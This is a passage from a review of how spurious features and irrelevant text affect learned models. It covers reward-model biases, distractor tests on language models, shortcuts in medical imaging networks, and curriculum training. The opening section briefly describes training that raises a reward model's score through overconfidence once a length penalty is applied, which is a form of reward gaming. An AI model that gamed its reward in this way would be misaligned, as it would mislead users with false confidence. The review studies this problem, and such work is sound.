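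Fein and colleagues reduced several of these biases by removing one direction from a reward model's internal activity, such as the one that separates long answers from short ones. This worked for length, expressions of doubt and, in some models, position, but not for agreement with the user, because it also reduced agreement when the user was right. Even where the method worked, the benefit could be small. Correcting for length raised the accuracy of the highest-scoring of 64 answers to each mathematics problem from 62.1% to 62.8%.

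Most of these tests measure the scores that reward models give, not the behaviour of language models trained on them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process by training a small language model with a length penalty subtracted from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers explain that spurious features are often correlated, so training that can no longer raise the score through one may do so through another.

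A test on a fixed set of answers can easily miss such a shift. This kind of training usually limits how far the language model moves from its starting point, with a constant *β* that sets the strength of the limit. At the theoretical optimum, the probability of an answer is proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/*β*).

Suppose one in a thousand of the model's answers is overconfident before training, and the reward model scores those answers 1 point too high and all other answers equally. A test set of 1,000 answers would contain about one overconfident answer, so the error would barely affect the reward model's accuracy. If *β* is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an overconfident answer by about 22,000, so overconfident answers then make up about 96% of the model's answers.

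Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed only on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a correction removed a bias or instead moved it to another feature or went too far, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known. To tell these outcomes apart, developers can examine the language model's answers after training and measure other features as well as the one they meant to correct. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed.

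## Language models tested with irrelevant text

In most of the experiments so far, distractors were present while a network learned. Most tests of large language models instead add irrelevant text to a question after training. The model's weights stay fixed, so a drop in accuracy shows that the text distracts the model during use, not that distractors slowed or corrupted its learning.

These tests are still relevant to learning when the prompt, the text a model receives, contains worked examples. The model then has to infer what to do from the examples, much as TabPFN infers from labelled rows which columns matter. The tests are also relevant when developers train a model on distracting text and measure what it has learned to ignore.

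### Adding distractors to arithmetic problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the first widely cited test of this kind in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. When they added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy fell markedly. Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) note in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* that models resisted distraction better when the prompt included example problems that also contained irrelevant sentences. A model can therefore learn from a few examples that some of the text is irrelevant, without any change to its weights.

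*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test that controls the number of distractors. A program draws a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. For example, campus A might have three shops and campus B one more than A, and the problem is to find the number in B. The program marks the chain of calculations that leads to the answer, then adds distractors, which are quantities outside that chain. Some distractors have a fixed value, and others depend on quantities already in the graph, such as a campus C with twice as many shops as B. No quantity in the chain depends on a distractor, so the answer stays the same. The program then turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them.

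Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems that needed two to five steps and contained 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems per condition. They mainly report step accuracy, which counts a solution as correct only if every equation is right and uses quantities the model has already defined. On five-step problems, increasing the distractors from 1 to 15 lowered step accuracy from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1.

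The final answers stayed more accurate than the steps, partly because the problems use arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. The steps are also scored strictly. A solution that calculates an unneeded quantity fails even path accuracy, which Yang and colleagues describe as a looser version of step accuracy. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be solutions that reached the right answer with harmless extra work.

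Yang and colleagues also report that the error rate grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors, *m*:

error rate ∝ *m*^*δ*.

For Grok-3-Beta, the paper reports an exponent *δ* of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems, but it does not define the error rate. If the error rate is one minus step accuracy, Grok-3-Beta's error on five-step problems rises from 57% with 1 distractor to 81% with 15, which implies an exponent of ln(81/57)/ln 15, or about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would require the error to grow 3.8-fold over that range, which would take it past 100%. The accuracies show that more distractors do more harm, but they do not support the reported exponent.

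Adding distractors also makes a prompt longer, so GSM-DC does not fully separate the effect of distraction from that of length. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) kept the length fixed at 300 records, about 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and changed only the kind of distractor. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 all lost the most accuracy when the distractors had the same format as the record the model needed. Distractors with names very similar to the correct record's name did less harm, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly with these.

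The number of reasoning steps mattered much less in the tests by Chatziveroglou and colleagues. They filled up to 90% of each model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, with encyclopedia pages, financial statements and news articles. The number of correct answers fell by 62.5% for GPT-4o but only 3.6% for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The prompt put the question before the documents and described them as context that might be useful. The number of steps may have made little difference because a model that loses track of the question in such a long prompt is as likely to fail an easy problem as a hard one. Each condition used only 56 problems, so small differences between conditions could be due to chance.

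### Text that resembles the question

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of distracting text across a wider range of tasks. Its test, NoisyBench, combines 11 existing datasets and gives each model the same 2,766 questions under four conditions: alone, with random documents, with random chat histories, and with text that resembles the question but does not help to answer it. The table shows scores for Gemini-2.5-Pro on four of the datasets, followed by two averages over all 11.

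| Task | Question alone | Random documents | Random chats | Text resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Questions that draw on several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Questions that test for social bias | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Customer service for a shop, using software tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Harmonic mean of all 11 (as reported) | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
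| Ordinary mean of all 11 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |

Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which gives low scores extra influence. Scores of 90 and 10, for example, have an ordinary mean of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18. Text resembling the question lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's harmonic mean score by 38% and its ordinary mean score by 29%.

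The choice of mean matters more for weak models. The largest drop Lee and colleagues report is 80.6%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3. Most of that drop comes from the shop task, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary mean fell 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

By either average, similar text harmed Gemini-2.5-Pro much more than random text, but the two conditions test partly different abilities. Text about the same subject can suggest a particular wrong answer, which a random document gives the model no reason to prefer, so the model has to judge evidence as well as ignore noise. The harm also varied by task. Similar text lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by only 4.5 points in competition mathematics, where the problem contains all the necessary information, but by 51 points on questions that draw on several documents, where the model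 must choose which passages to use.

Lee and colleagues also gave the models tools such as a document search and a calculator. The tools raised scores on questions presented alone but lowered them when distracting text was present. The researchers suggest that a conclusion drawn from a distractor can carry over into later steps and lead to searches that bring in more irrelevant text.

### Shorter and longer reasoning

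Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Lee and colleagues grouped questions by how closely the added text resembled them. As the resemblance increased, accuracy fell and the reasoning became longer. Longer added text did not lead to longer reasoning, so the amount of text does not explain the increase. The models may have used the extra reasoning to check whether the similar text was relevant.

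Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found instead that unrelated text shortened reasoning. They put passages from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics problems and science questions. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding, because they compared more and less similar distractors, whereas Rodionov and colleagues compared unrelated text with none. Unrelated text may shorten reasoning while text that looks relevant lengthens it.

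Shorter reasoning does not always lower accuracy. The largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered science questions after an unrelated question in the same conversation, yet its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. By contrast, when text by Shakespeare preceded the science questions, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was about two-thirds shorter and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

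Most of the lost reasoning was checking done after the first candidate answer. In traces from another model, Qwen3-32B, that answer appeared only 12% earlier with the added text, but the reasoning after it was 36% shorter. To test whether the irrelevant text caused the shortening, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished traces, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt and 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. The reasoning up to that point was the same in both cases, so the irrelevant text made the model stop sooner. In the traces, the model mentioned the text only briefly, if at all, and dismissed it as irrelevant.

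### Words that become likelier because they are in the prompt

A language model writes by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a word becomes more probable if it has already appeared in the prompt, even when it has nothing to do with the question. They call this *contextual entrainment*. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as

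log P(word | context and question) − log P(word | question alone),

which should be above zero on average for every word in the context.

Niu and colleagues had models complete factual statements, such as one about the colour of a mango's flesh, after a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word such as "Promotion". In all three cases, models became more likely to answer with a word from the added text, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The word's probability usually started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so even a hundredfold rise often leaves it unlikely. The effect matters most when the word was already a plausible answer or the model was unsure of the right one.

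False statements raised the probability of the wrong answers they mentioned more than true statements did. For example, when the model had to give the location of Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia". Related facts could also help. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" as completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but favoured "Spanish" when the prompt followed a sentence about the main language of Russia.

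In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied how entrainment changes with model size. In the model families they tested, larger models were less affected by misinformation but copied irrelevant words more. The researchers measured the change in a word's *logit*, the score that a model converts into a probability. Adding 1 to a logit multiplies the word's odds by about 2.7 relative to a word whose logit stays the same. Between models with 111 million and 13 billion weights, the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30. The boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97, so its odds rose by a factor of about 2 in the smallest model and 7 in the largest.

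Entrainment makes wrong words more probable, but irrelevant text can also lower the right word's logit. In an example from *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model has to name the capital of Germany, and the irrelevant sentence "Computers are useful" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. The odds of "Berlin" relative to a word whose logit does not change fall to about a third of what they were.

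The researchers traced part of this loss to a small number of *attention heads*, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. A head divides a fixed total of attention among the words in the prompt, so attention given to the irrelevant sentence leaves less for the question. In these heads, the irrelevant words raised their own probability but did little to lower the probability of "Berlin" directly. Support for "Berlin" fell mainly because the words of the question contributed less.

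This agrees with the attention measurements of Lee and colleagues, who studied arithmetic questions with added numerical details. Their model paid more attention to the irrelevant details when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This correlation doesn't show that the attention caused the errors, since harder problems might both spread a model's attention more widely and produce more wrong answers. *The Intrusion Pathway* provides evidence that attention to irrelevant text does cause errors. When the researchers stopped about ten attention heads, 1% of the total, from attending to the irrelevant text, four models regained on average 57% of the accuracy they had lost on four tasks, including GSM-DC. These models had about 7 or 8 billion weights, and blocking such heads may not have the same effect in much larger models.

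Niu and colleagues had separately found heads responsible for entrainment, and none of these were among the 20 heads most strongly linked to weaker support for the right answer. Copying irrelevant words and losing support for the right answer therefore seem at least partly separate.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Irrelevant text often has little effect on a strong model's average score. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The average accuracy of GPT-5.5 changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose by 8.5 points on one set of science questions.

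Individual answers changed much more. The researchers asked each question 20 times with invented words and 20 times without, and subtracted the differences that random variation alone would produce. The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Model | Change in average accuracy (points) | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 10.0 |
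| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 47.3 |

Gains on other questions mostly cancelled these losses. The affected questions differed between models, and one model's changes were, on average, uncorrelated with another's. A developer therefore cannot identify the risky questions by testing a different model. Even ten tokens of invented words had some effect. These words rarely overlap with the question or the answer, so Zhang and colleagues argue that copying words from the prompt cannot fully explain the changes.

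Most of these models answered without writing out their reasoning. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step reduced its loss on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 points to 6.4. Even a low reasoning setting removed most of GPT-5.4's instability, but raising the setting from medium to high did not reduce the worst losses further.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, published in late 2026, also found mixed results. It tested models on four-step deductions from written rules while increasing the number of irrelevant rules. Most of the openly available models stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B made no errors even with 128, but DeepSeek-R1-14B fell to 65% accuracy with 64. Neither a model's size nor whether it had been trained to reason determined how well it resisted distractors.

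*GraphNIAH* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on questions about networks of connections described within very long texts. Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44% as the text grew from 200,000 tokens to 922,000, while Gemini's fell from 71% to 60%, a change that could be due to chance. Replacing one kind of irrelevant text with another, such as essays with code, had no clear effect on either model. These comparisons do not show how much better the models would do without irrelevant text.

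Strong recent models can therefore often keep their average accuracy when the added text is plainly unrelated. The evidence is much weaker for text that resembles the information the model needs, because the largest tests with such text used models from 2025. None of these tests included the most capable models available in December 2026.

### Training on distracting text

Yang and colleagues also trained separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on 30,000 worked GSM-DC problems of 2 to 15 steps. The number of distractors in the training problems differed from copy to copy. The table shows step accuracy on new problems of the same lengths.

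| Distractors in training | Tested with distractors | Tested without distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% |
| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Moderate number | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| Mixture of the three levels | 73.2% | 78.1% |

Training on problems with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems that contained distractors and did not lower it on clean ones. The model trained and tested with distractors scored 78.0%, only 4 points below the model trained and tested without them. Barrett and colleagues found a much larger gap in visual puzzles. Llama-3.2-1B had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, which may have helped it separate relevant from irrelevant statements. Training on distractors helped much less on problems of 16 to 22 steps, where accuracy with distractors rose only from 13.2% to 18.6%.

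Training on problems with few distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by almost 15 points. This is puzzling because problems at this level that need 11 or more steps contain no distractors, so the training should closely resemble clean training. Yang and colleagues report one figure per condition and no margin of error, so the drop may reflect variation between training runs or some other difference between the training sets.

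Training on a mixture of levels gave lower accuracy than training on many distractors alone. The number of distractors varies more in the mixture than within any one of the lower levels, and its average is lower than at the highest level. Either the lower average or the different spread could explain the lower accuracy. Comparing training sets with the same average but different spreads would show whether spread itself does harm.

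Lee and colleagues got much worse results from training on worked answers. They trained three models on a broad collection of questions with added distractors, then tested them on NoisyBench. The table gives the harmonic means for two of these models when the prompt contained text resembling the question.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.6 | 41.6 |
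| Imitating worked answers | 16.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers | 31.5 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, also rewarding use of the helpful passage | 33.4 | 44.4 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the losses from imitation to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. That could explain the contrast with GSM-DC, where forgetting would do less harm because training and testing used the same kind of problem. The comparison covers only prompts with distractors, so it does not show whether the imitating models became more distractible or worse at the tasks overall.

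Rewarding the model for using the helpful passage reduced the share of reasoning that followed a distractor, which supports the idea that the model learned to filter its input. But for these two models, this reward added only about 2 points more than rewarding correct answers did. Lee and colleagues report a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5. However, the 11 task scores they list for that condition have a harmonic mean of about 44.7, so the true gain is probably about 9 points rather than 20.

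*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a newer language model, provides further evidence that training on distracting text can work. Documents that did not contain the answer lowered the model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%. After the developers trained it on questions accompanied by irrelevant text, the drop was 10%.

Ordinary training can also make a model more sensitive to irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3, whose developers release copies from each stage of training. Sensitivity to invented words emerged gradually as the model learned from general text. It rose substantially when the developers trained the model to imitate good answers, although accuracy hardly changed, and rose again when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. In two other model families, the finished versions were also more sensitive than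 the versions from before this later training. The comparisons do not show which part of the later training was responsible.

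## Spurious features found in medical and other working systems

Researchers who plant a spurious feature can measure its effect, but those studying real data have to work backwards from a suspicious result to a feature that might explain it. Most of the evidence from real data comes from medicine, where hospitals differ in how they take images and in how ill their patients are.

### How to find a shortcut nobody planted

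The simplest way to check for spurious features is to test the network at a new site. A shortcut based on one hospital's habits should fail at another, but a drop in accuracy does not identify the feature and may have a different cause.

DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes networks for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains. Doctors insert a drain after diagnosing the collapse, so such a network is likely to miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

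A *saliency map* highlights the pixels that most influence a network's output for one image. It shows where those pixels are but often not what matters about them. If the map highlights lung tissue, the network could be responding to disease or to the scanner's brightness setting.

Masking or swapping part of the input gives stronger evidence because it changes only that part. DeGrave cites a test of a skin-cancer system approved for use in Europe. Investigators compared the system's output before and after marking patients' skin with violet surgical dye, and found that it relied partly on the dye. This method works only for features that someone already suspects.

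Finally, investigators can train a second network to predict the suspected feature, such as the hospital, from the same images. Success shows that the images contain this information, but not that the first network uses it, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out.

### Pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined several of these methods in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of Indiana hospitals. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at the other two sites.

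The researchers scored networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from the two sites combined, but only 0.815 on Indiana images. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

The combined score is higher because it includes comparisons between hospitals. In about 73% of the pairs, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the images and used only the hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

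A second network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Information about the hospital was also spread across the image, so covering the token would not have removed it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

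Training and using a network at a single hospital would not necessarily help either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33%).

To test whether networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of equal size. Each had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals. The third column gives the score of a rule that uses only the hospital, calculated here from the pneumonia rate at each hospital.

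| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor, scores rose at the two training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to make predictions. The result agrees with the Waterbirds tests, in which networks relied more on the background as it became more reliable.

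The evidence that the shortcut made networks worse at recognising pneumonia is weaker. The Indiana scores fell, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.55 to 0.73 for the lowest score and 0.65 to 0.82 for the highest). In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals ranked patients within each hospital about as well as networks trained on that hospital alone (0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and 0.733 against 0.750 at NIH). It seems to have learned the shortcut in addition to features of the lungs, although the larger training set may have hidden some harm.

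### COVID-19 networks that relied on markings and positioning

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn.

The first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 images of other patients from NIH. The source therefore always predicted the label, and there was no minority group of images for which a shortcut based on source would fail. In a second dataset, the COVID-19 images and the other images came from the same region of Spain, but from different collections.

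Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from that dataset. On images from the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which dataset was used for training, according to DeGrave's later account. Drawing both kinds of image from one region did not prevent the problem.

Differences in how the images were chosen and labeled could also have explained the gap. Images in publications may show unusually clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and might include patients with normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore tried counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. It also remained with simpler networks. Sagawa and colleagues had found that larger models relied more on spurious features, but only when training gave minority groups extra weight,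 and the COVID-19 networks were not trained that way.

Saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark left and right, the edges of the image and other areas outside the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between one positive and one negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

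These swaps show that the markers and shoulders caused large changes in the output for those images, but they don't show how much of the networks' overall accuracy depended on these features. Genuine signs of disease were also available to learn. When the researchers trained another kind of network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones, it made the lungs cloudier and also altered the markers and borders.

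Testing at a new site can miss a shortcut that works at both sites. Positive and negative images differed in patient positioning in both datasets, so networks that relied on positioning could have scored higher on the other dataset too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This estimate assumes that shortcuts explain all the performance lost when the networks were tested on the other dataset.

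### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Recent medical systems often start from a *foundation model*, a network trained on a large dataset and then adapted to many tasks. In pathology, these models analyse microscope images of tissue. How the images look depends partly on each laboratory's stains and scanners.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) took the 50 images that each of ten models represented as most similar to a given image, and compared how often they shared its cancer type with how often they shared its medical centre. Cancer type had the stronger influence in only one model. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) found that the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy for all but one model.

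Those figures measure what the models represent, not what a diagnosis based on them would use. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes two studies that come closer to measuring use. Kömen and colleagues audited 20 models with images from 34 centres. When they deliberately linked the centre to the label, models with greater access to technical cues tended to make more errors. Zhang (2026) filtered hospital information out of one model's features. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the model's information about disease therefore did not depend on recognising the hospital.

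Other audits test models that answer medical questions about images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. They removed the images, and separately replaced the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

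| Input | Original options | Wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Text and image | 66.3% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5 did better than guessing only when it had the original options, so the wrong options must have helped reveal the right one. With the image, unrelated options made the questions easier. GPT-5 therefore used the images, but it also got some help from the options on the original test.

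*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models from 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six tests when given the questions without the images. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes correct guesses. On a test with four options, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

Their second experiment avoids this difficulty. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it outscored every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. High accuracy on that test therefore doesn't prove that a model can interpret an X-ray.

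Test designers can reduce such cues but may not remove them all. *NeuroQA* (2026), a test on brain scans, balanced the answers and removed question templates that gave the answer away, but a model that saw only the text still scored 49.4%, compared with 39.5% for guessing. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of six medical datasets, lists further cues, including unusually specific answer options and marks on the image that point to the target.

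### Spurious features in ordinary photographs

Medical datasets might be unusual because hospitals differ so much. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) searched for spurious features in 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each class, it examined the five units in a network's last hidden layer that contributed most to recognising that class. Crowd workers looked at the five photographs that activated each unit most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judged whether the unit responded to the object itself or to something else.

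The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five units were spurious. The researchers chose classes on which networks were especially accurate or inaccurate, so these figures do not give the rate for ImageNet as a whole. They may also have missed spurious features, since they examined only five units per class and the less important of these were more often spurious.

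To measure how much a network relies on spurious features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions and tested a different, standard network. Without noise, it recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object.

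*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found features that are harder to describe. The researchers repeatedly removed the pixels that mattered least to a network's confidence until 5% of each CIFAR-10 photograph remained. The network was still about 95% accurate on these fragments, while four people averaged 19%, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, a network needed about 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the image's edge. In a pizza image, they outlined the plate and table, and in a traffic light image, they were in the sky.

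The researchers then trained new networks on the fragments alone. These networks classified new fragments almost as accurately as the original networks classified whole images, which Carter and colleagues take as evidence that the fragments contain real statistical patterns.

Another possible explanation is that the arrangement of the remaining pixels reveals the original network's answer, because that network had seen the whole photograph before its confidence determined which pixels to keep. New networks could learn to use that arrangement instead of a pattern that was already in the photograph. Networks trained on random 5% fragments, which cannot reveal an answer in this way, scored only 50–54%. Also, a network that can classify a fragment may still use the rest of the image when it has the whole image.

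### How representative the published cases are

Researchers tend to investigate and publish striking failures, so the cases above do not show how common shortcuts are. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* reports that only 6–13% of papers on AI in medical imaging test a model on outside data. It also cites a review of such tests, which found that performance fell in 81% of studies.

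Shortcuts may not have caused all of those drops in performance. A new hospital may have different patients, milder disease or a different labelling standard. Mount Sinai's labels, for example, included pneumonia if a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used.

Some searches for shortcuts also find none. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, that property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both available in a widely used public dataset, but neither was available in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. One of the three was a version of the Spanish COVID-19 collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used. The two studies' results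 are compatible, because a dataset can be free of differences in sharpness and contrast and still contain revealing markers or positioning.

None of these researchers varied the number of misleading features or the variance of their values. Zech and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment, but they changed only how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. Each hospital's markers, scanners and patient positioning also occur together, so comparing hospitals cannot show whether several weak cues do more harm than one strong cue.

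## Trials of training methods meant to reduce the harm

Trials of training methods can also test what causes the harm. If a method counters one suspected cause and changes nothing else, an improvement is evidence for that cause. But many methods also add labels, data or tuning, any of which could raise accuracy by itself.

### A teacher that sets the mix of puzzles

Because the order of training mattered more when distractors were present, Zheng and colleagues trained a second network, the *teacher*, to control the training data of the puzzle-solving network, the *student*. Each category of training puzzles has its own rule, such as AND applied to position. At each step, the teacher sets the share of each category in the student's next training batch. The teacher's inputs include the student's recent loss and accuracy in each category. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the student's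 accuracy on held-out puzzles as the reward.

With the teacher, the student's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 79.8% on PGM and from 72.9% to 78.3% on RAVEN. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a good training order reduces the harm from distractors. A reviewer asked how they could be sure, since a planned order might raise accuracy for other reasons.

The small puzzle sets come closest to an answer, because Zheng and colleagues used the teacher both with and without distractors.

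| Training order | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Type and size puzzles mixed throughout | 81.0% | 58.2% |
| Size puzzles, then type puzzles | 79.5% | 58.4% |
| Type puzzles, then size puzzles | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Best fixed order that ends with both kinds mixed | 81.8% | 62.1% |
| Teacher | 82.1% | 67.6% |

Compared with mixing the puzzles throughout, the teacher raised accuracy by 1.1 points without distractors and 9.4 points with them. It removed about 6% of the errors in the first case and 22% in the second, so the higher starting accuracy without distractors does not fully explain the difference. This is the paper's best evidence that the teacher helps against distractors.

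The size of the benefit is less certain. Zheng and colleagues emphasise the teacher's 15.1-point gain over training on the type puzzles alone, which was the weakest condition. The teacher beat the best fixed order, which ends with size puzzles and scored 65.9%, by only 1.7 points. They don't specify which puzzles they used to test each order. If they tested that order only on size puzzles, its score is not comparable, and the teacher's lead over the best comparable order is 5.5 points. They also give only one figure per condition, and Jahrens and Martinetz found that identical runs of another network on PGM differed by about 9 points.

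### What the category labels contribute

Using the teacher requires each puzzle's category, while training the student alone does not. Zheng and colleagues also tried giving the student this information directly, by adding the category to its loss so that it had to learn both the category and the answer. The table shows accuracy on PGM.

| Student | Alone | With teacher | With categories in the loss | With both |
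|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues' network | 62.8% | 68.9% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues' network | 68.1% | 79.8% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| The same, with separate parts for shapes and lines | 70.3% | 85.1% | 84.1% | 88.9% |

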